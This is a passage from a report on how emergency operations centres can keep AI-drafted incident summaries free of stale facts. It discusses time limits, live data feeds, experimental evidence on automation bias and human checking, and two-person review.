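where $L_k$ is the limit for that type. Its expiry time is therefore $t + L_k$. When a CAP alert has no expiry time of its own, this limit can serve as the recipient's policy that OASIS allows.

The next table applies the rule at 16:30 to the first report on each matter in the invented fire. The illustrative limits are 60 minutes for roads and shelters and 120 minutes for casualties. Evacuation zones have no limit because they stay in force until an official changes them.

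| First report | Age in minutes | Limit | Age test | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 9 closed, 14:10 | 140 | 60 | Flagged | Open, 15:40 |
| Shelter at the school, 14:30 | 120 | 60 | Flagged | Fairgrounds, 16:05 |
| Three injured, 15:00 | 90 | 120 | Passes | Two injured, one dead, 16:20 |
| Zone 4 warning, 14:20 | 130 | None | Does not apply | Order, 15:55 |

The age test catches the road and shelter information. The casualty count is wrong but passes the age test, so only the replacement step catches it. If the county issued its evacuation order as a CAP Update that refers to the 14:20 alert, the software can replace the warning without first establishing that both messages concern Zone 4.

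A later record can replace an earlier one only if somebody has entered it, and in the invented fire two of the four later records arrived by phone. If the shelter manager's call has only been noted in a notebook, the age test at least prompts someone to phone the shelter. If the hospital's call is only on a sticky note, the "three injured" count stays within its age limit until 17:00, forty minutes after the hospital reported a death. A 60-minute limit would have flagged the count at 16:00, but shorter limits create more work. An EOC that tracks 40 roads by phone would need to make about 40 calls an hour with a 60-minute limit and 80 with a 30-minute limit.

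Once the later records are in, "Route 9 is open" is 50 minutes old at 16:30 and passes the age check until 16:40. That limit may be too long, because wrongly reporting a road as open is much worse than wrongly reporting it as closed. With a 30-minute limit for open roads and a 60-minute limit for closed ones, the software would also flag the reopening, and somebody would check that the fire hadn't returned to the road.

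In the fifth step, the software blocks all four lines of the county's 16:25 web update if the page shows only its publication time. Those lines are the four wrong sentences in the earlier draft. The step would also block a correct line on that page, so somebody has to ask the press officer when the county learned each fact.

Two details of the data can defeat the rule:

- **The place.** If the software stores the shelter's place as "the school", a record for "the fairgrounds" looks like a second shelter and replaces nothing. For shelters, the place should be the area they serve, with the address as the part that can change. An area with several shelters also needs an identifier for each one.
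- **The time zone.** Subtracting 22:40 from 16:30 gives an age of minus 370 minutes, which is below every limit. The software should convert all times to one zone and reject any fact that still appears to come from the future.

### Filling the facts from a live feed

A more radical remedy is to keep the model away from fast-changing facts. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes a version of this argument in *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk*. Cal Fire's chatbot had given an outdated containment figure and, according to R Street, often answered "I'm not sure" to questions about evacuation orders. R Street blames a 2023 executive order that told California's agencies to consider pilot projects for generative AI. R Street thinks this led Cal Fire to look for a use for the technology instead of starting from what residents needed to know.

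R Street proposes automated feeds that publish containment figures as soon as crews report them, and database connections that collect evacuation orders from the counties. For questions whose answers rarely change, such as what to pack, it recommends a page of approved answers. It describes these measures as proven and much cheaper than a chatbot, but gives no costs or test results. The core of the argument doesn't depend on price, because a containment percentage is a single database value that a program can copy exactly, whereas a language model might produce an older value or a made-up one.

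An EOC that still wants a written summary can have the model write "Route 9 is [status] as of [time]" and have ordinary software fill both gaps from the latest record, so the model never handles the values. The Open Geospatial Consortium's *OGC Climate and Disaster Resilience Pilot IV* (2025), an engineering report on generative AI for wildfires, suggests the weaker measure of supplying models with real-time data when an emergency is changing quickly. A model given that data has the current value but can still write an old one, as models often do when they have both.

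The text around the gaps can still be out of date. If the model has read the deputy's message, it may write "Buses will take the longer route because of the closure" a few lines below a gap that the software fills with "open". The designers should keep fast-changing facts out of both the model's source text and its sentences. The software should also fill the gaps before a reviewer approves the draft, and alert her if a value changes afterwards.

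### Where feeds fall short

Feeds lag behind events, as the shelter map's morning synchronisation shows. R Street's containment feed could be no more current than the crews' reports. An ICS-209, which includes the percentage contained, may come only once a day, and a feed that relied on it would then update only daily. That would still be clearly better than the chatbot's six-day-old update, and the as-of time beside the gap would show readers how old the figure was.

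Feeds also fail, sometimes without any obvious sign. The *Work Zone Data Feed Registry*, a US government catalogue, logs feeds that move to a new address, begin to require a password-like key, or are removed from the list because they are old or unmaintained. A drafting tool that still uses the old address may get nothing, and an empty list of closures could be mistaken for a sign that no roads are closed. The file's generation time can help detect this. OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, for Ohio's traffic data service, includes an optional field for how often the feed updates, in seconds. If a feed should update every 60 seconds and its latest file was generated 20 minutes ago, the software should mark every road in it as unknown.

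Agencies can disagree too. Suppose the fire returns to Route 9, and the deputy closes it again by radio at 16:20 while the highway department's feed still lists it as open. A rule that favours the newest record would correctly show the road as closed if a dispatcher has logged the call, but a rule that always trusts the road's owner would dangerously show it as open. The ICS-209 instructions apply an owner-based rule to evacuations and shelters, which only the authority having jurisdiction should report, to avoid conflicting figures. That works for decisions an agency makes itself, such as an evacuation order, but less well for observations, because the deputy can see the road and the highway department may not be able to. When two recent records conflict about a road, the software should leave the gap unfilled and show both to a person.

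The hardest problem is information that never enters a feed. The Red Cross expects its shelters to appear on its map "in most cases" and tells people who have to evacuate to ask local officials for the nearest temporary evacuation point. Open Net Zero's *National Shelter System*, a catalogue copy of older FEMA map information, notes that Illinois had opted out of the programme, so the map showed none of its shelters. The archived description in Data Rescue Project's *HIFLD OPEN National Shelter System Facilities* warns users not to rely on a federal map of shelter buildings to tell whether a building is operating during an emergency. A tool connected to that map could send families to a school that is closed.

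Casualty counts may have no live feed, since the hospital in the invented fire reports them by phone. The software can instead use a log entry such as "two injured, one dead; hospital, by phone; 16:20", which has everything the rule requires and can fill the casualty line as reliably as a highway record fills the road line. The case for live feeds is therefore strongest for roads and evacuation zones, where an agency already keeps a current record. For shelters and casualties, an EOC would probably gain more from having someone type up each call as it comes in. Until someone has typed up the call, the line should read "not confirmed since 15:00", with the old figure beside it.

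## Experiments on people checking machine output under time pressure

Someone has to approve an AI-drafted summary before an EOC uses it, so the EOC depends on how well people check a machine's work. Psychologists have measured this by giving people an aid that is usually right and recording what they do when it is wrong. The participants have mostly been pilots, students, online workers and doctors.

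### Acting on wrong advice and missing what has no flag

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from a machine without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues trace both to the habit of using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information.

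The reviewer in the invented fire makes a commission error if she approves "Route 9 is closed" while the highway department's feed on her other screen lists the road as open. She makes an omission error if the drafting tool marks doubtful lines in yellow but leaves the outdated Zone 4 line unmarked, and she skips that line.

Haste also makes people miss things whether or not they have an automated aid, so isolating the aid's effect requires a comparison group that does the same work at the same pace without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a group. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced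 these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Both groups had the same joystick task and amount of time, so haste cannot explain the difference. Judging from the test statistics, this comparison covered about 64 of the 80 students, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

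The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Participants followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, even though they underrated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. These estimates don't support the explanation that they trusted the aid too much. A notice on a draft that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little, because the reviewer probably believes that already.

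The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid got about 11 more right than students without it. On the 12 where it failed, they got about six fewer right. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would lower the overall score if it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which an EOC can't do, because six wrong evacuation zones would do more harm than eleven misspelled road names.

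Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's alert system gave a false engine fire warning. During preparation, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but nearly all of them still shut down an engine. Pilots train to act quickly on fire warnings, so a usually sensible habit may partly explain the shutdowns. The magazine does not give the number of pilots.

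Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The joystick task was designed to compete for attention in this way, and phone calls do the same in an EOC.

### What a time limit changes

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied the time pressure on participants, who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying printed rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine for each alien and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Some participants saw this advice at the start, while others had to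 answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

The researchers created time pressure with a 60-second countdown beside each puzzle and another timer for the whole session. The countdown turned red at zero, but participants could carry on. In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers or without them. In the table, *overreliance* is the share of flawed recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

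| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 66 | 86 | – |
| No AI, timers | 51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timers | 77 | 76 | 41 |
| Advice first, timers | 74 | 41 | 59 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 79 | 79 | 36 |
| Own answer first, timers | 76 | 55 | 44 |

Time pressure lowered the accuracy of people without AI by 15 points. People who saw the AI's advice first lost only three points, because the AI was often right, but they repeated many more of its mistakes. An EOC that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy could easily miss this, because its summaries would look nearly as good in a busy hour as in a quiet one while more of the tool's errors got through. The 59 per cent figure somewhat overstates the harm, since half of the flawed recommendations were acceptable medicines.

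The first experiment, with 159 people, found no clear increase in overreliance under time pressure. Each participant alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. After a timed block, participants tended to keep working at the same speed without the timer, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers do the same, someone who has rushed through drafts during a wind shift may keep rushing after the wind drops.

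In some experiments, time pressure has reduced reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Both results could be explained if pressure makes people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own.

Two luggage-screening experiments partly support this idea. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the machine's advice came before they inspected the X-ray, the shorter time lowered performance both for people who had the machine and for those who didn't. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time lowered performance only for people without the machine. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with the machine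 mostly did worse than the machine would have done alone.

Overriding good advice also does harm. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises research by Rice and Keller (2009) on a highly reliable aid. Operators with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and scored lower than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its recommendations more often and matched or beat its score. In a simulated drone search for targets, time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

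The tool's accuracy varies during an incident, so an EOC can't assume it is accurate enough for reviewers to hurry. In a quiet hour, nearly every line may be right because nothing has changed since the last summary. After a wind shift, several lines may be stale at once, just when reviewers have the least time. Time pressure would then make them rely more on the tool when it was less reliable.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

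Medical experiments show how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

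| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise (%) | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

All three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points in the least experienced group and by 37 in the most experienced. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

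According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Ten per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians accepted wrong suggestions less often than the radiologists did, perhaps because they knew more about their patients, whereas the radiologists had little besides the image and the suggestion.

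*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chances of making the right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability could rise tenfold only if it started very low). Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

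Researchers have now run similar trials with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received model advice containing errors with physicians who received error-free advice. All had trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Trust or Verify*, a registration that appears to be for the same trial, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the planned dates as May to July 2025.

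Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports figures that seem to come from this trial. The comparison group scored 84.9 per cent and the other group scored 14 points lower. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses differed by 18.3 points. If these are the trial's figures, both groups had AI advice, so the 14-point gap measures how much worse wrong advice is than right advice, although Patel presents it as the effect of exposure to AI. The gap can't show that the physicians would have done better without the model. It also can't show whether their training helped, since they were all trained.

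A cardiology trial had more encouraging results for human checking. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations and that the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5 per cent figure includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it may omit subtler ones.

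### Drafts that clinicians edit and send

Answering patients' online messages is closer to the EOC reviewer's job, because a clinician reads a machine's draft, edits it and sends it to someone who may act on it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. They often felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

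These clinicians evidently did not accept everything the machine wrote, although a simple account of automation bias might predict that they would. But an edit is weak evidence that someone checked the facts. A doctor can soften the tone of a message and leave the wrong dose in it, just as an EOC reviewer can shorten a sentence about Route 9 without finding out whether the road is open. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* quotes the researcher Bitterman, who considers human review essential but incomplete, because providers who rely more on models could miss harmful errors.

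AI drafts save so little time that careful checking could use it all up. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports New York University research that found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system used 19.4 per cent of the drafts, or about one for every four they left unused. If each used draft saves 20 seconds, spending more than about five seconds on each unused draft would cancel the saving.

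AI errors can add to the time doctors spend writing to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports this finding from the university's analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. An EOC may save more time per draft, since a situation report takes longer to write than a reply to a patient, but it should count the checking time before it claims a saving.

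### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. People who almost never find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

A simple model shows how the second of these reactions works. Suppose each statement in a draft gives the reviewer a certain amount of doubt, $x$. For correct statements, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for wrong ones a bell curve centred on $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. She questions any statement whose $x$ exceeds a threshold. If $e$ is the share of statements that are wrong, $C_m$ the cost of missing an error and $C_f$ the cost of questioning a correct statement, the threshold with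 the lowest expected cost is

$$x^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_m}\right).$$

As errors become rarer, $(1-e)/e$ grows and the threshold rises. The table uses $d = 2$, and its figures are illustrative.

| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Share of errors missed | Errors released | Correct statements questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
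| 200 | 4 | 16% | 32 | 127 |
| 20 | 4 | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 16% | 3 | 158 |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows. In the second row, the tool makes a tenth as many errors, but the number she releases falls only from 32 to 12 because she misses a larger share of them. If she missed the same share, she would release about 3. She would release more errors with the better tool than with the worse one only if the share she missed grew faster than the number of errors fell.

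In the third row, she treats a miss as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold returns to where it was. She then questions about one correct statement in six, which is reasonable for a line about an evacuation zone but would waste time on the spelling of a councillor's name.

In most of the experiments, the machine output contained far more errors than a good drafting tool should produce. Thirty per cent of the suggestions were wrong in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' study, and 40 per cent of Swaroop and colleagues' recommendations were flawed. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to reading text, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors from a good tool than from one that was wrong as often as the advice in those two studies. The cardiology trial is a reason for caution, since cardiologists caught most hallucinations even though few responses contained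 any.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) covers an aid's first failure after it has repeatedly worked correctly. The researchers tested wrong advice and missing advice separately. An EOC's first badly stale draft may well also arrive after weeks of good ones.

### How an EOC differs from a cockpit or a clinic

Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, but an EOC reviewer may have to search three systems and phone a shelter manager who doesn't answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, so EOC reviewers could be more likely than the students were to accept a machine's errors.

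Unlike a mammogram, the facts of an incident can also change during review. A road can reopen while a reviewer reads the sentence about it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis comes from fixed written cases. Its experiment gave physicians AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, which is closer to an EOC's conditions, and it too found signs of overreliance.

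EOC reviewers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They usually have minutes to check a draft, while the luggage screeners had seconds to check an image. A reviewer who took the hospital's call will notice that the draft omits a death. But she may know little about fire behaviour or shelters, and non-specialists tend to agree with wrong advice more often.

*Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that a language model's confident wording may make people less critical than a bare alert would, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly. None of the experiments in this section used EOC staff, so their percentages are poor forecasts for an EOC. However, students, pilots and physicians have all shown a tendency to trust machine output too much, and emergency staff probably share it.

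### Deciding before seeing the draft

A reviewer can write down the current status of the road, shelter, casualties and evacuation zone from the records before she opens the draft. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, participants under time pressure repeated 44 per cent of the AI's flawed recommendations when they answered before seeing the advice, compared with 59 per cent when they saw the advice first. Advice that came second also worked better in the luggage experiments. Having her own list also lets the reviewer see what the draft has left out.

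Answering first took timed participants 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Doing this for four facts would add about a minute to a review, and for 20 facts nearly five minutes. The delay would be longer in a real review, because the puzzles had all the necessary information on the screen. It makes sense to limit this step to the few facts that could get someone killed if wrong.

The benefit is also narrower than the drop in overreliance suggests, since overall accuracy hardly differed between the two orders. The benefit was concentrated among people who tended to copy the AI. In an exploratory analysis of timed participants who received a mixture of formats, answering first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The tendency to copy was fairly stable, and behaviour in the first half of a session predicted behaviour in the second. An EOC could use practice drafts to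 find out which reviewers most need the extra step.

The false alarms here come from the reviewer's own mistakes. If she misreads the deputy's 14:10 message and writes "closed", she may reject a draft that correctly lists the road as open. Swaroop and colleagues mention the related risk that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. They did not measure how often people rejected correct recommendations, so we don't know how common these false alarms are.

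### Highlighting doubtful words

Software can highlight the parts of a draft that a model rates as uncertain. This directs checkers' limited time to a few lines, but it can also lead them to miss errors in the lines left unmarked, which are called omission errors. Skitka's aid similarly alerted students to events on gauges and at waypoints, and students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce. Highlighting only unsupported lines will also leave stale ones unmarked.

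In a draft of 40 statements, two of them wrong, a highlighter that marks 80 per cent of wrong statements and 10 per cent of correct ones would produce on average 1.6 useful highlights and 3.8 false alarms. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take less than three minutes, but about seven highlights in ten would be false, and a reviewer could soon learn to ignore them.

Adding an explanation to each highlight may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a machine's decisions do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Highlights are probably more useful when the reviewer can check the reason for them at once, such as an as-of time that has passed its limit or a later record about the same road. Reviewers still need to read the lines that are not highlighted.

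### Making sources quick to open

It is reasonable to infer from the correlation between difficult checking and deference that easier checking would make people defer less, but the flight experiments limit how much improvement an EOC can expect. Most of the students and pilots followed the machine, even though the students could see the correct gauges by moving their eyes and the pilots had just been reminded of five other fire indicators. Quick links help a reviewer who has already decided to check, but they do much less to make her decide to.

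A tool can remove part of that decision by showing the source's words and as-of time beside each statement, with any later record on the same matter underneath. The reviewer then sees "closed, 14:10" and "reopened, 15:40" without clicking. If she needs ten seconds to compare each statement with its records, a draft with 20 statements takes a little over three minutes. False alarms would come mostly from true statements paired with the wrong source and from later records about a different stretch of road.

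### Planting known errors

An EOC can put deliberate errors into drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. Every experiment with wrong advice works this way, so the method is well established as a measurement, but that doesn't show whether it improves attention. If a miss counts as four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold model predicts that planting enough errors to raise the number of wrong statements from 20 to 40 in 1,000 lowers the share of errors missed from 60 to 46 per cent. It also raises the share of correct statements that the reviewer questions from 1.2 to 2.9 per cent. These figures come from a formula, and real reviewers may react differently.

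Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. If she catches 60 per cent of the planted errors and finds three real ones in the same drafts, there were probably about five real errors, and two got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Invented town names are easy to catch and would inflate her catch rate. Old road closures, superseded shelter locations and missing hedges are fairer tests.

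A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches six of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. With two planted errors in each draft and five minutes to review it, the 100-error test takes more than four hours, not counting the time someone else spends writing the errors.

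A planted error could reach the public. Software could remove the errors after the review, but a fault like the one in Summit County, where the alert changed after the employee previewed it, could leave one in. Using drafts made from the log of a past fire avoids this risk. Reviewers will know that it is an exercise and probably look harder than usual, so the catch rate is likely to be a best case. Giving them the same time limit as in a real incident and interrupting them with phone calls would make the exercise more like an ordinary shift.

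## Studies of two-person review

An EOC can also require a second person to check and approve each summary before anyone uses it. Two-person review is meant to catch the first reviewer's lapses, such as misreading a time or skipping a line. It helps less the more often both reviewers make the same mistakes.

The second reviewer is independent of the first reviewer's verdict if he checks the draft before he learns what she decided, and independent of her sources if he gets his facts from somewhere else. He can easily have the first without the second, for instance if he reads the draft alone but opens the same county web page she did. If she hands him the draft and says "I've been through this, it's fine", he may have neither.

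### How much a second reader adds

Let $m$ be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses. If $r$ is 0, one reviewer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same error. If $r$ is 1, they always miss the same errors. Suppose an objection from either of them is enough to get a line corrected. The errors that get through are then those that both miss, and their share is

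$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

The first term is the share both reviewers would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap from their shared blind spots. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, $r = 0$ | Both miss, $r = 0.5$ | Both miss, $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 40% |

If a reviewer working alone misses 30 per cent of errors, adding a fully independent second reviewer reduces that to 9 per cent, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 19.5 per cent. If each reviewer also relaxes because the other is there, and their individual miss rate $m$ rises to 40 per cent, the pair misses 28 per cent, almost as many as one careful reviewer alone. Once $m$ passes about 42 per cent, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer.

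Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak, because some errors are harder to see than others. Nearly any reviewer would question a town called "Whata Bod" but could miss an outdated road closure that sounds plausible. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently questions 10 per cent of the correct statements, the pair questions 19 per cent.

An EOC can estimate $r$ for its own staff by planting errors in practice drafts. Suppose two reviewers separately check drafts containing 100 planted errors, and each misses 30, including 20 that both miss. Then $r$ is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52, and the second reading catches roughly half as many of the first reviewer's missed errors as it would if the reviewers' misses were independent.

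### Crews with the same faulty aid

An experiment in Skitka's report to NASA compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. They did the same simulated flying task, with the same kind of imperfect aid, as in the experiment with solo students. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

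On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), apparently the journal version, makes the stronger claim that teams and individuals were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

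"No significant difference" is the safer wording. A rough calculation from the published average and spread suggests that if partners had missed events independently, pairs would have missed about 1.5 fewer of the six events than individuals did. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment was large enough to detect a gap of that size. If partners' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would have been about 0.7, which could easily have gone undetected. So the experiment is good evidence against the 9 per cent in the table, but much weaker evidence against the 19.5 per cent.

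Training helped more than adding a second person did. Skitka told some participants about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and they followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The added training had no effect on missed events. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying "Verify" beside each one helped significantly.

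The co-pilots had a harder job than an EOC's second reviewer in one respect, because they had only ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red and get the pilot to act, while a second reviewer has minutes. But the reviewer probably also has other work to get back to, as the co-pilots did. In a parallel NASA study, crews of professional pilots showed automation bias too, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

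### Less effort when someone else is checking

Psychologists had reasons to expect either result. Skitka recounts a 1920 experiment in which 93 per cent of participants thought of more word associations with other people present than alone. But people who share responsibility for a task often put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka also describes a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three came up with only 75 per cent as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The same groups made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

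Watching for flashes is very different from reading a situation report, but it is the evidence that most resembles checking. If sharing the work doubled each reviewer's miss rate from 30 to 60 per cent, two reviewers would together miss 36 per cent of errors even if their misses were independent, compared with 30 per cent for one reviewer who knows that nobody else will look.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin gave 36 participants three tasks like those in a chemical plant's control room, including monitoring and cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. Some participants had sole responsibility for everything, and others had a partner. This is close to the situation in an EOC, where reviewers also have other work and a tool that is usually right.

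A later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two more experiments comparing people who cross-checked alone with people who had a partner. The experiments also tested whether feedback on each person's own performance could prevent loafing.

The idea behind individual feedback is easy to apply to drafts. Two signatures at the bottom of a summary don't show who checked Route 9. If each reviewer records what they checked and against which source, a skipped line can be traced to the reviewer who missed it.

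### Double checks on hospital wards

Nurses have used two-person checks for decades, usually for high-risk medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes practice as ranging from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. Asking "This is ten milligrams, isn't it?" primes the second nurse. According to the review, a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse thought independently.

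The best-known summary of the evidence is a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, but later papers disagree about what it concluded. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that double-checking by nurses "is not an effective intervention" for reducing errors when giving medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, apparently describing the same review, reports more cautiously that there is insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. The cautious version is more reliable because most of the comparative studies did not define an independent check or measure whether nurses made one. Studies that may have contained very few independent checks cannot show that such checks fail.

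Some studies do favour a second check. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checking and 2.12 with double checking. That is a 29 per cent reduction, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 double checks, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that it mattered clinically. In the intensive care study, double checking lowered the risk of omitted antimicrobial doses by 30 per cent.

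If the double check was a second look of the same kind, the older comparison also gives a hint about correlation. A pair that lets through 71 per cent as many errors as one person has an $r$ of about 0.6 if $m$ is 30 per cent. The true value of $m$ is unknown, but this estimate fits the crew experiment reasonably well.

Surveys are less useful. In *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, an Ethiopian survey, not always double-checking was associated with roughly 3.5 times the risk of error. However, both the checks and the errors were self-reported, and some of the "double checks" may have been one person looking twice. The paper also cites a US trial in which double-checked doses were associated with fewer errors of any type.

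*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. Units with no second check were not significantly worse than units that checked every drug. Checking alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the units with no second check should then have done worst. Differences in the units' patients, workload or willingness to report errors are a more likely explanation.

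Simulations let observers see how people carry out a check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff had made before the double check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but passed it. In the other 15, they seem not to have checked that step. The count does not show how many other errors the checks stopped, so 29 out of 29 is not a failure rate. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check list. Slightly under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 per cent did each of the other items.

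These simulations suggest two separate changes for an EOC. A short list of the facts to check can help prevent skipped steps. It would not have helped in the 14 cases in which both nurses checked a step that contained an error and missed it. In those cases, the second nurse would have needed to work out the answer before hearing the first nurse's.

Even if ward checks worked perfectly, they would only partly apply to an EOC, because nurses compare a medicine with a written prescription and an EOC has no such fixed document.

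### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone carriers.

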